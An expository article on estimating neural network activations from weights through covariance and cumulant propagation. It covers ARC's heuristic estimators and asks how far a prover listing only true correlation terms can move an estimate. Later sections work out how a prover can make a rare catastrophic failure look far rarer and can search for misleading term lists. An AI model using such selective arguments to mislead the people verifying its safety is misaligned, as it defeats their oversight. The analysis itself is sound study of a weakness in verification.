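# Cherry-picked correlation terms and estimates of neural network activations

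## How an activation estimate is built from independence and correlation terms

Each neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. The result, called the neuron's activation, varies from input to input, so people who want a single number usually take its average over some distribution of inputs. They can estimate that average by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean activation. They can also try to calculate it from the weights alone, by tracking averages and correlations through the layers.

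An exact calculation from the weights is nearly always infeasible. The usual shortcut is to assume at first that the activations vary independently, then correct for this by adding correlation terms, each of which describes how two or more activations actually vary together. A large network has far more of these terms than anyone can compute, so a person or machine has to choose which to include, and may have a stake in the result. Can someone who adds only true correlation terms argue for any activation estimate they like? The answer depends largely on what exactly they control, which in turn depends on how the estimate works.

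### Why work from the weights

Sampling is hard to improve on for estimating ordinary averages, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) acknowledge in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They write that seeing a circuit output 1 on each of a thousand random inputs is much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because sampling cannot miss a key consideration the way a heuristic argument can.

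Sampling works poorly for rare events. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, where all three worked, describes a second network that checks a model's answers and outputs 1 if an answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of that output is the probability of a catastrophe. If the probability is one in a billion, a million samples will almost surely contain no catastrophe, so the sampled average will be zero. Christiano and colleagues give an extreme example in which distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 takes about 2^256 samples, while for many circuits, reasoning about the circuit's structure can distinguish them in exponentially less time.

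*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an output neuron crosses a high threshold in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. The networks had random weights and four hidden layers, with 256 neurons to a layer. Sampling with N inputs does worse than answering "zero" once the event's probability falls below 1/N. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, the paper's method kept the relative error under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

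A sampled average also cannot show which features of the circuit produce the result, because it would be the same if someone scrambled the circuit beyond recognition without changing its outputs. A calculation from the weights has to use those features. Christiano and colleagues think this distinction is important but admit they cannot make it precise. Their ultimate motivation is the possible use of their work on machine-learning systems, and they tentatively hope such calculations can help explain why those systems behave as they do.

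The method works surprisingly well for estimating plain averages on random networks. For the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four, but with eight hidden layers their most elaborate version lost to sampling. Their guarantees cover only random weights. They leave trained networks, whose weights have structure from training, as an open problem, which matters because those are the networks people have reasons to argue about.

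### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator does the calculation. This program takes a mathematical expression, such as the average output of a particular network, and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value.

A heuristic estimator can be compared to a proof verifier, a program that checks a purported proof of a mathematical statement. The verifier outputs "proved", "disproved" or "no verdict", and it stays at "no verdict" until it receives a valid proof. A heuristic estimator returns a number even when it has received no arguments, and changes the number as arguments come in. This is also why it takes a set of arguments, whereas a single valid proof is enough for a verifier. If Alice has a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimator needs both reasons to make an all-things-considered guess. Neither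 program looks for arguments itself. ARC says explicitly that the estimator's only job is to turn the arguments it receives into an estimate.

ARC illustrates the updating with a toy sum, which adds up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the twenty whole numbers from 101 to 120. Someone who has computed none of the digits should guess 4.5 for each, the average of 0 to 9, which gives a total of 90. If the estimator then receives an argument showing that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. An argument showing that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, the estimate is the exact answer. Every earlier estimate is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given the arguments received so far, but later arguments could overturn it.

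In the digit example the default comes from having no reason to favour one digit over another. For networks the default that matters concerns products. The average of a product XY depends on how X and Y are related, and often nobody knows how they are related. The presumption of independence is the rule of guessing, in that case, that they are unrelated:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

where E stands for the average, or expected value. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. How many numbers x up to N are there for which x and x + 2 are both prime? If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 1/ln²N, and there should be about N/ln²N such twin primes. The formula grows without limit as N grows, so there should be infinitely many, which is the twin prime conjecture. The estimate took two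 lines, and the conjecture had no proof when Christiano and colleagues wrote about it.

The next step is to correct the estimate for correlations between x and x + 2. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the estimate. Together, all the known corrections raise it by about 30%. For x and x + 1, assuming independence also gives N/ln²N pairs, but the correction removes essentially the whole estimate, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even and the only such pair is 2 and 3.

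Christiano and colleagues use this to distinguish errors due to chance from errors due to a relation that no one has noticed yet. For example, the rule gives about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding two or none by chance would not be very surprising. The probabilities inside the calculation cover only this first kind of error. The argument about x and x + 1 assigns probability 1 to a false conclusion, and that probability doesn't account for the possibility that someone will later notice the parity argument.

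What should a good estimator do with the arguments it receives? Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties.

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear. Given the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY equals a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs. If someone can prove that X is never negative, there is a matching argument after which the estimate of X is never negative either, whatever else the estimator receives.
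- An argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X where it was.
- Repeating arguments, or giving them in a different order, changes nothing.
- Where the arguments offer no reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

An estimator can easily violate linearity, which requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. Consider an estimator that uses only proven upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between the best ones. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The four products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule estimates each as 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to exactly 1. Linearity fails here because the midpoint rule ignores the presumption of independence, which would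 have given each product an estimate of 1/4.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They left out one appealing property, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a valid argument can move it further away.

### Means and covariances in a circuit

Correlation terms are easier to understand in an arithmetic circuit than in a neural network. An arithmetic circuit starts from input numbers and fixed constants and combines them, two at a time, by addition and multiplication. Each number in the circuit is a node. The inputs z1, z2 and so on are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of the final node.

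Mean propagation is the crudest method. It goes through the nodes in order and keeps one number for each, an estimate μ of its mean. An input gets 0 and a constant gets its own value. A sum gets the sum of its two terms' means, which is exact because averages always add. A product gets the product of its two factors' means, which relies on the presumption of independence. The method can fail on very small circuits, such as one that multiplies the input z1 by itself. The estimate is 0 × 0 = 0, but the average of a squared standard normal is 1.

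Covariance propagation keeps more. For every pair of nodes it also stores an estimate σ of their covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. That definition already contains the corrected rule for multiplication. If node k is the product of nodes a and b, then

μ_k = μ_a μ_b + σ_ab

which is exact so long as the three numbers on the right are. The added σ_ab is the correlation term.

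The method then has to work out how the new node k covaries with each other node ℓ, because later products may need it. Sums give no trouble, since the covariance of a sum with ℓ is just the sum of the two covariances. For a product the answer depends on how a, b and ℓ interact all at once, and pairwise covariances do not settle that. Christiano and colleagues fill the gap by treating the three as jointly Gaussian, the many-variable version of the bell curve, which gives

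σ_kℓ = μ_a σ_bℓ + μ_b σ_aℓ

The reasons given for choosing a Gaussian are modest. For a given set of means and covariances, it is the distribution with the most entropy, which roughly means the least additional structure. And if the real distribution is not Gaussian, nobody can say in advance in which direction it will differ.

The worked example is a circuit that computes the product of a = z1 + z2 and b = 1 + z2. Mean propagation gives a mean of 0 for a and 1 for b, so it estimates the product as 0 × 1 = 0. But z2 appears in both factors, so they are correlated. Covariance propagation accounts for this in stages. The covariance of z2 with itself is its variance, 1. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so the covariance of b with z2 is also 1. Neither does adding the independent z1, so the covariance of a with b is 1. Adding this to the product of the means gives an estimate of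 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this. The product is z1 + z2 + z1·z2 + z2², and only z2² has a nonzero average, which is 1.

A circuit with n nodes has on the order of n² pairs, and in many circuits most of the covariances are tiny. Sparse covariance propagation computes only some of them, which are chosen by an argument, a list of pairs of nodes. The estimator computes the covariance of each pair on the list, called a tracked term, and uses 0 for any other covariance it needs. If several people submit lists, the estimator merges them. The running time grows with the size of the circuit plus the number of pairs on the merged list. As the list grows to include all pairs, the estimate approaches that of full covariance propagation.

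Merging automatically gives some of the desired properties. A pair that appears on two lists counts once, and the order of the lists makes no difference.

In the example, the covariance of a with b makes the whole difference between 0 and 1 at the final multiplication, but an argument that lists only that pair leaves the estimate at 0. Christiano and colleagues do not work through this case, but the result follows from their rules. The estimator computes the covariance of a with b by adding the covariance of z1 with b to the covariance of z2 with b. Neither is on the list, so both count as 0, and their sum is 0. To move the estimate to 1, an argument has to list z2 with itself, z2 with b, and a with b.

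Christiano and colleagues report that full covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They give no figures and say they cannot formally justify the claim.

### Terms of higher order

Covariances describe pairs. Some relations only show up among three or more quantities at a time, and joint cumulants extend the method to these. The cumulant of a single variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two variables is their covariance. For three variables it is what remains of the average product after everything that means and covariances can account for has been taken away:

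κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

The general definition follows the same pattern. The average of the product of n variables equals a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups, where each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. One division puts all the variables into a single group and contributes the cumulant of order n, so the equation fixes that cumulant once the lower ones are known. Christiano and colleagues describe this cumulant as the part of the average that is intrinsically of order n.

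We can now generalise the presumption of independence to any set of variables. If nobody has pointed out an interaction among them, we take their joint cumulant to be zero. For two variables, this is the original presumption. For three, it is the Gaussian assumption used in covariance propagation, because every cumulant of a Gaussian above the second order is zero. Christiano and colleagues think zero is not the right default, but they offer it as better than nothing.

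A small circuit that is not in the paper shows the effect of a third-order term. It computes z1²·z2² one multiplication at a time: first p = z1·z2, then q = p·z1, then r = q·z2. The true average of r is 1. Covariance propagation correctly gives p and q means of 0. For the last step it needs the covariance of q with z2, but the product rule gives 0 because every mean in the rule is 0, so the estimate for r is also 0. The rule omits the three-way cumulant of p, z1 and z2. No two of these variables are correlated, but p is the product of the other two, and the cumulant equals the variance of z1 times the variance of z2, which is 1. Including it raises both the covariance of q with z2 and the estimate for r to 1.

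If the circuit computes p and then squares it, the variance of p is enough to estimate the same quantity correctly, without any third-order term. The terms that matter therefore depend on both what the circuit calculates and how it does so.

Cumulant propagation goes through the nodes in the same way as covariance propagation, but updates cumulants instead of covariances. In the sparse version, an argument includes a list of groups of nodes of any size, and every cumulant not on the list is treated as zero. For pairs, sparsity reduces computation time by at most a factor of n. For large groups, it can reduce exponential time to a manageable amount, but because the number of possible groups grows rapidly with their size, someone has to choose the few worth computing.

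### From circuits to ReLU neurons

A layer in an ordinary neural network forms weighted sums and passes each one through a nonlinear function, rather than multiplying activations by one another. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The weighted sum before the ReLU is called the neuron's pre-activation.

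Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give the rules for moving means and covariances through such a layer. The weighted sum is the easy half. The mean m of the pre-activation is the same weighted sum of the incoming means, plus a constant. Its variance is

s² = Σ w_i² v_i + 2 Σ w_i w_j c_ij

where w_i is the weight on incoming activation i, v_i is that activation's variance, c_ij is the covariance between activations i and j, and the last sum runs over all pairs. No assumption is necessary so far.

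The ReLU step needs one. Wright and colleagues take the pre-activation to be Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s, and then the average activation has a closed form:

E[ReLU] = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula gives 0.399 when m = 0 and s = 1, and 0.083 when m = −1 and s = 1. In the second case, the pre-activation is negative on average, but the activation's mean is still above zero because the pre-activation is sometimes positive.

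The covariances affect this formula only through the spread s. With m held fixed, the derivative of the average activation with respect to s is φ(m/s), which is always positive, so a larger s always means a higher average activation. A tracked covariance c_ij raises the estimate by increasing s when w_i w_j c_ij is positive, and lowers it by decreasing s when that product is negative. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the signs of the two weights as well as on the correlation.

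An estimator that passes only means and variances from layer to layer, and tracks no covariances between different activations, produces the mean-field estimate. This is the neural-network counterpart of treating every node as independent, and several published methods use only this estimate. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, show with a simple example that it can be arbitrarily wrong. A network copies one standard normal input into 100 hidden units and averages the copies. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1. The mean-field calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a variance of 1/100. The ratio between the true and estimated variances grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

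Kuang and Lin calculate only the variance in their example, but the ReLU formula also gives the mean activation of a ReLU neuron that takes the average as input. The true mean activation is 0.399, and the mean-field estimate is 0.040. The covariances account for all of the missing variance. There are 4,950 pairs of copies, each with a covariance of 1 and two weights of 1/100, so each tracked pair adds 0.0002 to s². All the pairs must be tracked to add the missing 0.99.

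Covariances can also lower an estimate. Suppose two hidden ReLU neurons receive the same standard normal pre-activation, and an output neuron subtracts one activation from the other before applying its own ReLU. The two activations are always equal, so the output is always 0. Each activation has a variance of 0.341, so the mean-field calculation gives their difference a variance of 0.682 and estimates the output's average as 0.33. Including the covariance between them, which is also 0.341, reduces both the variance of the difference and the estimate to 0.

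Computing a covariance like that one requires a rule for pairs of ReLU neurons. Wright and colleagues derived one as an infinite series in the correlation between the two pre-activations. The leading term is the covariance of the pre-activations multiplied by Φ(m/s) for each neuron. In the example just given, the leading term is 0.25, the first two terms sum to 0.330, and the whole series sums to 0.341. The first few terms therefore give a close approximation, which improves as the correlation weakens. Kuang and Lin have since found a closed formula for ReLU and several other functions.

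The weak point is the Gaussian assumption. Wright and colleagues defend it with the central limit theorem, under which sums of many roughly independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, and they also mention maximum entropy. This is a reasonable loose justification for wide layers, but it is easy to find cases where the assumption fails. Kuang and Lin construct a hidden unit that takes only the values 0 and 2, with equal probability, and a later unit that fires only if the first exceeds 3, so the later unit never fires. The matching Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and it exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. Covariances between units cannot correct this error because there is only one hidden unit. The error comes from the shape of a single distribution, which only its higher cumulants describe.

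Wu and colleagues propagate cumulants through ReLU networks. The product rules for arithmetic circuits don't apply directly to a ReLU, so they first expand it in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian inputs. For polynomial activation functions, they prove that the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network and K is the highest cumulant order they track. In their experiments, the error for ReLU networks follows the same curve once the network is wide. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

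Their analysis also helps identify which terms matter. In a random network of large width n, the covariance between two different pre-activations is typically of size 1/√n, while the variance of a single pre-activation does not shrink with n. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are large for the same reason. When Wu and colleagues removed the two refinements that handle such terms properly, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. Their method tracks terms in a fixed scheme based on their order, so nobody has to choose them. For trained networks, no comparable scheme comes with a guarantee.

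### What the prover controls

When there is a choice of which terms to track, a prover lists the terms, and a verifier runs the estimator on that list and relies on the resulting estimate. Either may be a person or a machine.

A prover has less influence than an ordinary advocate because it can only list the names of terms, such as "neurons 12 and 87 of layer 3", and can't set their values. The estimator computes each value from the weights, the input distribution and the other terms on the list. If the propagation rules give neurons 12 and 87 a covariance of 0.2, the estimate uses 0.2, even if the prover would prefer 0.9. The prover can't change the weights or the propagation rules. It also can't remove a term that someone else has listed, because the estimator merges all lists.

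The prover's remaining choice is which correlation terms to include. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, so there are 2^32,640 possible lists of pairs for that layer alone, even without higher cumulants. Each list yields an estimate. Sparse propagation does not require a reason for including or omitting a pair. It treats a missing pair's covariance as zero whether the covariance is negligible, nobody has examined it, or the prover examined it and disliked its effect on the estimate.

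The prover's choice of terms can also change the values computed for the terms it includes. In the circuit (z1 + z2)(1 + z2) discussed above, the covariance between the two factors is 1, but the estimator computes it as 0 if the prover leaves out the earlier pairs from which it follows. A tracked term is sure to have its true value only if the list also contains the terms used to compute it and, past the first nonlinear step, only if the Gaussian assumption or the tracked higher cumulants describe the distribution correctly. A verifier who wants the terms to have their true values must also require the prover to include the terms used to compute them.

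## How far a choice of terms can move the estimate

A prover can mislead a verifier using only true terms, even on a very small circuit. For example, one circuit computes z1·z1 − z2·z2 from two independent standard normal inputs. Each square averages 1, so the true average of the difference is 0. When the list is empty, the estimator puts each square at 0, so the estimate is also 0. If the prover lists only z1 paired with itself, the estimator computes the variance of z1, which is 1, and the estimate rises to +1. If the prover lists only z2 paired with itself, the estimate falls to −1. If the prover lists both, the estimate is 0 again.

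Everything in these lists is true, yet two of them give a wrong answer. The empty list gave the right answer only because its two errors were the same size and cancelled, so correcting just one of them made the estimate wrong. The prover can still cause this problem when an estimator always keeps variances and lets the prover choose only pairs of different nodes. In the circuit z1(1 + z1) − z2(1 + z2), for example, it can choose only the covariance of z1 and 1 + z1.

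The reachable range is the set of estimates a prover can produce. Here it contains only −1, 0 and +1, so the prover can produce a wrong estimate but not an arbitrary one.

### Misleading by chance and by choice

A true argument can make an estimate worse even when nobody intends to mislead. Christiano and colleagues show this with a sum A + B + C, where each number is either +1 or −1. Nothing favours either value, so the estimate starts at 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, and the estimate moves to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues think even an ideal reasoner would sometimes be misled in this way.

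If all combinations of signs are equally likely, learning that A = 1 makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time, when B and C are both −1, and improves it the rest of the time. But suppose a prover knows all three numbers and reveals just one. Unless all three are equal, one of them differs from the other two, and revealing that one moves the estimate away from the truth. All three are equal only a quarter of the time, so the prover can mislead in three cases out of four, whereas someone who picks a number at random would mislead in one out of four.

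A verifier can avoid this weakness by using proofs only to establish bounds. Without any proofs, the sum is known to lie between −3 and 3. The proof that A = 1 narrows this to between −1 and 3. A biased person can choose which bounds to prove, but no valid bound excludes the true sum, so the verifier doesn't need to know who supplied it or why. A best guess is a single number within the interval, and a true fact can move it further from the true sum.

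### The reachable range of a finite sum

The simplest case to analyse is a sum in which each argument reveals one term. Christiano and colleagues discuss one such sum, the total weight of all the round trips through a graph that visit every point exactly once. A graph with 20 points has 19!, or about 10^17, of these trips if direction counts, which is too many to add up, but anyone can pick out one trip and compute its weight. They say the estimate of the total should then rise by the amount that this weight exceeds the estimator's default guess for a typical trip, or fall by the amount that it falls short.

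Let b be the estimate before any arguments, and let c_i be the amount by which term i changes it. If S is the set of terms that the prover reveals, then

estimate = b + Σ c_i, summed over the terms in S

The prover gets the highest estimate by revealing exactly the terms with positive c_i, and the lowest by revealing exactly those with negative c_i. If the positive c_i add up to P and the negative ones to −M, the estimate can range from b − M to b + P. The true value, which includes every term, is b + P − M. The highest estimate therefore exceeds the true value by M, the combined size of the negative c_i left out.

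The prover can also get close to any number in between. It can start with only the negative terms, which give the lowest estimate, then remove them one at a time and add the positive terms one at a time until it reaches the highest. Each step raises the estimate by the size of one term, so for any target in the range, some reachable estimate is off by at most half the size of the largest term.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the twenty decimal digits described earlier add up to 78, so the first valid argument, which raised the estimate from 90 to 90.5, made it slightly worse. The paper doesn't consider a prover who chooses which digits to reveal, but such a prover could produce estimates from 58.5 to 109.5 by revealing only correct digits. Each unrevealed digit is guessed to be 4.5, so the estimate is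 highest when the prover reveals only the nine digits that are 5 or more, and lowest when the prover reveals only the other eleven.

The problem grows with the number of terms. Suppose that there are N terms, each of size a, with independent random signs and a default estimate of 0. Most of the terms cancel, so their sum is typically of size a√N. But the positive terms, which make up about half of the total, add up to about aN/2. Counting only the positive terms can therefore produce an error of order √N times the sum's typical size, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

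In a hypothetical sum of 10,000 terms, each independently +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, the total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it is usually between about −1 and +1. The positive terms alone add up to about +50 and the negative terms alone to about −50. A prover who lists just 100 positive terms, 1% of all the terms, moves the estimate by +1, as much as the whole sum typically amounts to. Correcting the estimate can also take many terms. If the true total is 0 and the prover has listed all 5,000 positive terms, someone has to add 4,900 of the 5,000 negative ones to bring the estimate back to within 1 of the true total.

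Terms of equal size are the worst case. The width of the reachable range is the sum of the sizes of all the terms. When the signs are random, the typical size of the total is the square root of the sum of the terms' squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the range is at most √N times as wide as this typical total, and it reaches that limit only if all the terms have the same size. If the 10,000 terms instead have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the range is only about 7.6 times as wide as the typical total, because a few large terms dominate both. A prover benefits most from a quantity made up of many small contributions that nearly cancel.

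All of this assumes that the estimator doesn't extrapolate from the listed terms to the rest. An estimator that did, as a pollster does from a sample, would do much worse here. Given 100 terms of +0.01, it would treat all 10,000 as +0.01 and return +100 instead of +1. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that doesn't extrapolate for the sake of explanation, but this also limits how far a chosen list can move the estimate.

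### Infinite sums

A finite sum always has a bounded reachable range. Some infinite sums have no bounds at all, even when the sum itself is finite. Christiano and colleagues consider

X = Σ f(x)/x^s, for x = 1, 2, 3, …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 at random and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1. The variance of X is Σ 1/x^(2s), which is finite because 2s is greater than 1. It follows that X is finite with probability 1. The positive terms alone have an expected total of Σ 1/(2x^s), which is infinite because s is less than 1. So a prover can raise the estimate as high as it likes by revealing only positive terms, or lower it without limit by revealing only negative ones. Revealing some of the terms first, however many, doesn't prevent this, because the terms that remain still have infinite totals on both sides.

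The prover may need many terms, though. With s = 2/3, the sum has a variance of about 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.9. To reach an estimate of 100, the prover must examine roughly the first 300,000 terms and reveal the half that are positive. To reach 200, it must examine about 2.4 million, because the total of the positive terms grows only as the cube root of the number examined.

The prover can also steer the estimate towards a particular value, such as 7, instead of driving it to infinity. The method is the one Bernhard Riemann used in the nineteenth century to prove his rearrangement theorem. The prover reveals positive terms until the estimate passes 7, then negative terms until it drops below 7, and keeps alternating in this way. Neither kind of term runs out, because both have infinite totals. Each time the estimate crosses 7, it overshoots by at most the size of the last term.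 Since the terms shrink towards zero, the estimates get as close to 7 as the prover wants.

Riemann's theorem concerns the order of the terms, whereas the output of a heuristic estimator doesn't depend on the order of the terms in a finite list. These are compatible because after any finite number of steps, the prover has revealed only some of the terms, and it has chosen which ones. Even if the prover continues forever and eventually reveals every term, the estimates converge to 7 instead of X.

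### A neuron with a hundred inputs

In a neural network, the choice of covariances affects the estimated average activation by changing the estimated spread of the pre-activation. Suppose a ReLU neuron has 100 inputs, each with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1. Of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, half have a covariance of +0.04 and half have −0.04, arranged at random. The random arrangement ensures that such inputs can exist, since some orderly arrangements of the same covariances would give certain combinations of inputs a negative variance.

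The variances contribute 100 × 0.01 = 1 to s², the variance of the pre-activation. Each pair contributes 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (±0.04), or ±0.0008. The positive and negative pairs cancel, so the true value of s² is 1. If the pre-activation is roughly Gaussian, the mean activation is 0.399, which is also the mean-field estimate.

A prover who lists only the 2,475 positive pairs adds 1.98 to s². This raises the spread s from 1 to 1.73 and the estimated mean activation from 0.40 to 0.69. To lower the estimate, the prover lists negative pairs. Listing 1,250 of them brings both s² and the estimate to 0. Listing more would give a negative variance and reveal that something was wrong. The estimate can therefore range from 0 to about 0.69. There are 2^4,950 possible lists, but only 3,726 different estimates, because all pairs of the same sign have the same effect. Most of these estimates are less than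 0.001 from their neighbours.

Terms that have little effect on the true mean activation can still let a prover cause a large error in the estimate. If the signs of the covariances had been random instead of arranged to cancel exactly, the covariances would typically have changed s² by only 0.056, and the true mean activation would have been between about 0.39 and 0.41. An honest verifier could have ignored every covariance and been off by about 0.01, while a prover who selects among the same covariances can cause an error of 0.29.

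Greater width makes this worse, even though covariances in the random networks of Wu and colleagues typically shrink like 1/√n as the width n grows. The number of pairs grows like n² and each pair's weight product shrinks like 1/n, so the total that the positive pairs add to s² grows like √n. If the neuron above had 10,000 inputs, with weights of 0.01 and covariances of ±0.004, the true mean activation would still be 0.40, but a prover could raise the estimate to 1.83. The estimate grows more slowly than the variance s² because it depends on the standard deviation s.

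The effect is largest for rare events, which are a main reason for working from the weights. Suppose the 100 inputs feed a detector that outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. With s² = 1, the Gaussian calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Listing all the positive pairs raises this to about 1 in 530. Listing 625 of the negative pairs lowers it to less than 1 in a trillion. Real inputs could have either set of covariances, so neither estimate looks impossible. A prover who wants a model to look safe can therefore list about an eighth of the available pairs and make a failure appear hundreds of thousands of times rarer than it is.

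Covariance terms into a ReLU neuron can't push the estimate of its mean activation below max(0, m), where m is the mean of the pre-activation. They affect only s, while m depends only on the incoming means. As s shrinks to 0, the Gaussian formula for the mean activation falls towards m if m is positive and towards 0 otherwise. The same limit holds without the Gaussian assumption, because a ReLU's average output is never lower than the ReLU of its average input.

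The limit allows larger relative errors for neurons that are usually off. If a neuron like the one above had m = 1, its true mean activation would be 1.08, and the prover could move the estimate only between 1.00 and 1.30. With m = −1, the true value would be 0.083 and the range would be 0 to 0.30, so the prover could make the estimate more than triple the true value or reduce it to zero.

### Terms that change other terms

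So far, each listed term has had its true value. But in a deep network, a prover can reduce a late term to 0 by omitting the earlier pairs it depends on, as in the circuit (z1 + z2)(1 + z2). A ReLU in between doesn't prevent this, because every term in the series for the covariance of two activations has the covariance of their pre-activations as a factor.

The prover can also give a late term the wrong sign by omitting an earlier one. In one example, four activations x1 to x4 each have a variance of 1. The covariance of x1 with x2 is +0.5, the covariance of x3 with x4 is −0.3, and the others are 0. One neuron in the next layer adds x1 and x3, and another adds x2 and x4, with biases that give both sums a mean of 0. The true covariance between the sums is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and after the ReLU, the Gaussian series gives +0.052. If the prover omits only x1 with x2, the estimator computes −0.3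 for the sums and −0.071 after the ReLU. If the prover omits only x3 with x4, the results are +0.5 and +0.135. In all three cases the prover lists the pair of late neurons and the estimator follows its rules correctly, but the pair's computed value depends on the rest of the list.

Listing the positive terms and omitting the negative ones therefore stops working in deep networks. An early term may have no effect unless a later one is also on the list, and adding a third may reverse the effect of both. The range of reachable estimates is still bounded if the list of possible terms is finite, but adding up the positive and negative contributions separately no longer gives its ends.

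Early terms also get around the limit of max(0, m), because they can change m itself, while covariances among a neuron's own inputs can't. Suppose an output neuron subtracts the activation of neuron B from that of neuron A, and A and B are copies of the hundred-input neuron with separate, independent inputs. Full covariance propagation gives A and B the same mean, so m = 0 and the output's estimated mean is 0.33. If the prover lists all the positive pairs for A and 1,250 negative pairs for B, A's mean rises to 0.69 and B's falls to 0, so m becomes 0.69 and the output's estimate becomes 0.84. Adding covariances in the last layer alone can't bring the estimate below 0.69, more than twice the full calculation's value, so a correction has to include terms from the layer where the prover made its selection.

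### What the prover has to know

To mislead, a prover needs to know the sign of each term's effect but not the true answer. In a simple sum, the positive terms alone always give an estimate at or above the truth. For a single neuron, the sign of a term's effect is the sign of the product of two weights and a covariance. Anyone with the network can read off the weights, and can calculate the covariance or estimate it from samples.

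The information makes a large difference. Imagine a prover that can't tell which of the 10,000 terms of ±0.01 are positive but can submit lists and see the estimates. If the true total is 0, a random list of about half the terms gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5. After trying a million random lists and keeping the best, the prover would typically get to about +2.4. A prover that knows the signs gets to +50 on the first attempt. (A prover that submits terms one at a time can of course discover the signs from the estimates, which takes 10,000 attempts instead of a million.)

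Finding out which terms are positive takes computation. To list 100 positive terms, the prover must examine about 200, and to list all of them, it must examine all 10,000. For covariances, examining every term means doing the full calculation that a sparse list was supposed to avoid. This is feasible in one layer, where the number of pairs grows with the square of the width, but much less so for high-order cumulants. The verifier does less work because it computes only the listed terms. A prover with more computing power can therefore select from terms that the verifier never computes, and that extra power is normally the reason for using a prover.

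In a deep network, the prover also has to know how each term affects everything downstream. Finding the most misleading list may be very hard because the terms interact, but the prover can settle for a fairly misleading one. It can run the verifier's estimator, add or remove a term, and keep the change if the estimate moves in the direction the prover wants. Differentiating the estimate may make this search faster. Wu and colleagues train small networks by differentiating their estimates. A prover could similarly attach an adjustable factor to each term and compute how sensitive the final estimate is to all the factors at once, though Wu and colleagues don't discuss this use.

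### Any value, a range, or only some values

Whether a prover can argue for any estimate depends on how large the terms are and how their sizes add up. Mathematicians have studied the same question in terms of a series' achievement set, which is the set of all totals obtained by keeping some terms of the series and dropping the rest. *Levy-Steinitz theorem and achievement sets of conditionally convergent series* (2017) lists the possible forms of this set for series of real numbers.

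A series is conditionally convergent if it converges but the absolute values of its terms add up to infinity. The achievement set of such a series is the whole real line. Christiano and colleagues' sum with s between 1/2 and 1 is almost surely conditionally convergent, so the prover can argue for any value.

If the sizes of the terms have a finite total, the achievement set is bounded but may have gaps. For example, the sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to 1.645. The first term is larger than all the others combined, which total 0.645, so the reachable estimates form two intervals, one for totals that include the first term and one for totals that don't. Each interval is 0.645 wide, and the gap between them is 0.355. Making some of the terms negative shifts the whole set without changing its shape. According to *Subsums of conditionally convergent series in finite dimensional spaces*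 (2018), the achievement set is a Cantor set if, from some point on, each term is larger than the sum of all later ones, as with 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on. A Cantor set contains no interval, so there are unreachable values arbitrarily close to every reachable one.

A verifier may also use one list for several estimates, such as the averages of several neurons. *Three conditionally convergent series* (2018) proves that for any three such series, a single selection of terms sends each of them to plus or minus infinity. The theorem doesn't give the prover a choice of direction for each series. For some sets of four series, no selection works for all of them. Asking for several related estimates from the same list therefore restricts a prover somewhat, but the prover can still make estimates of up to three unbounded quantities diverge together.

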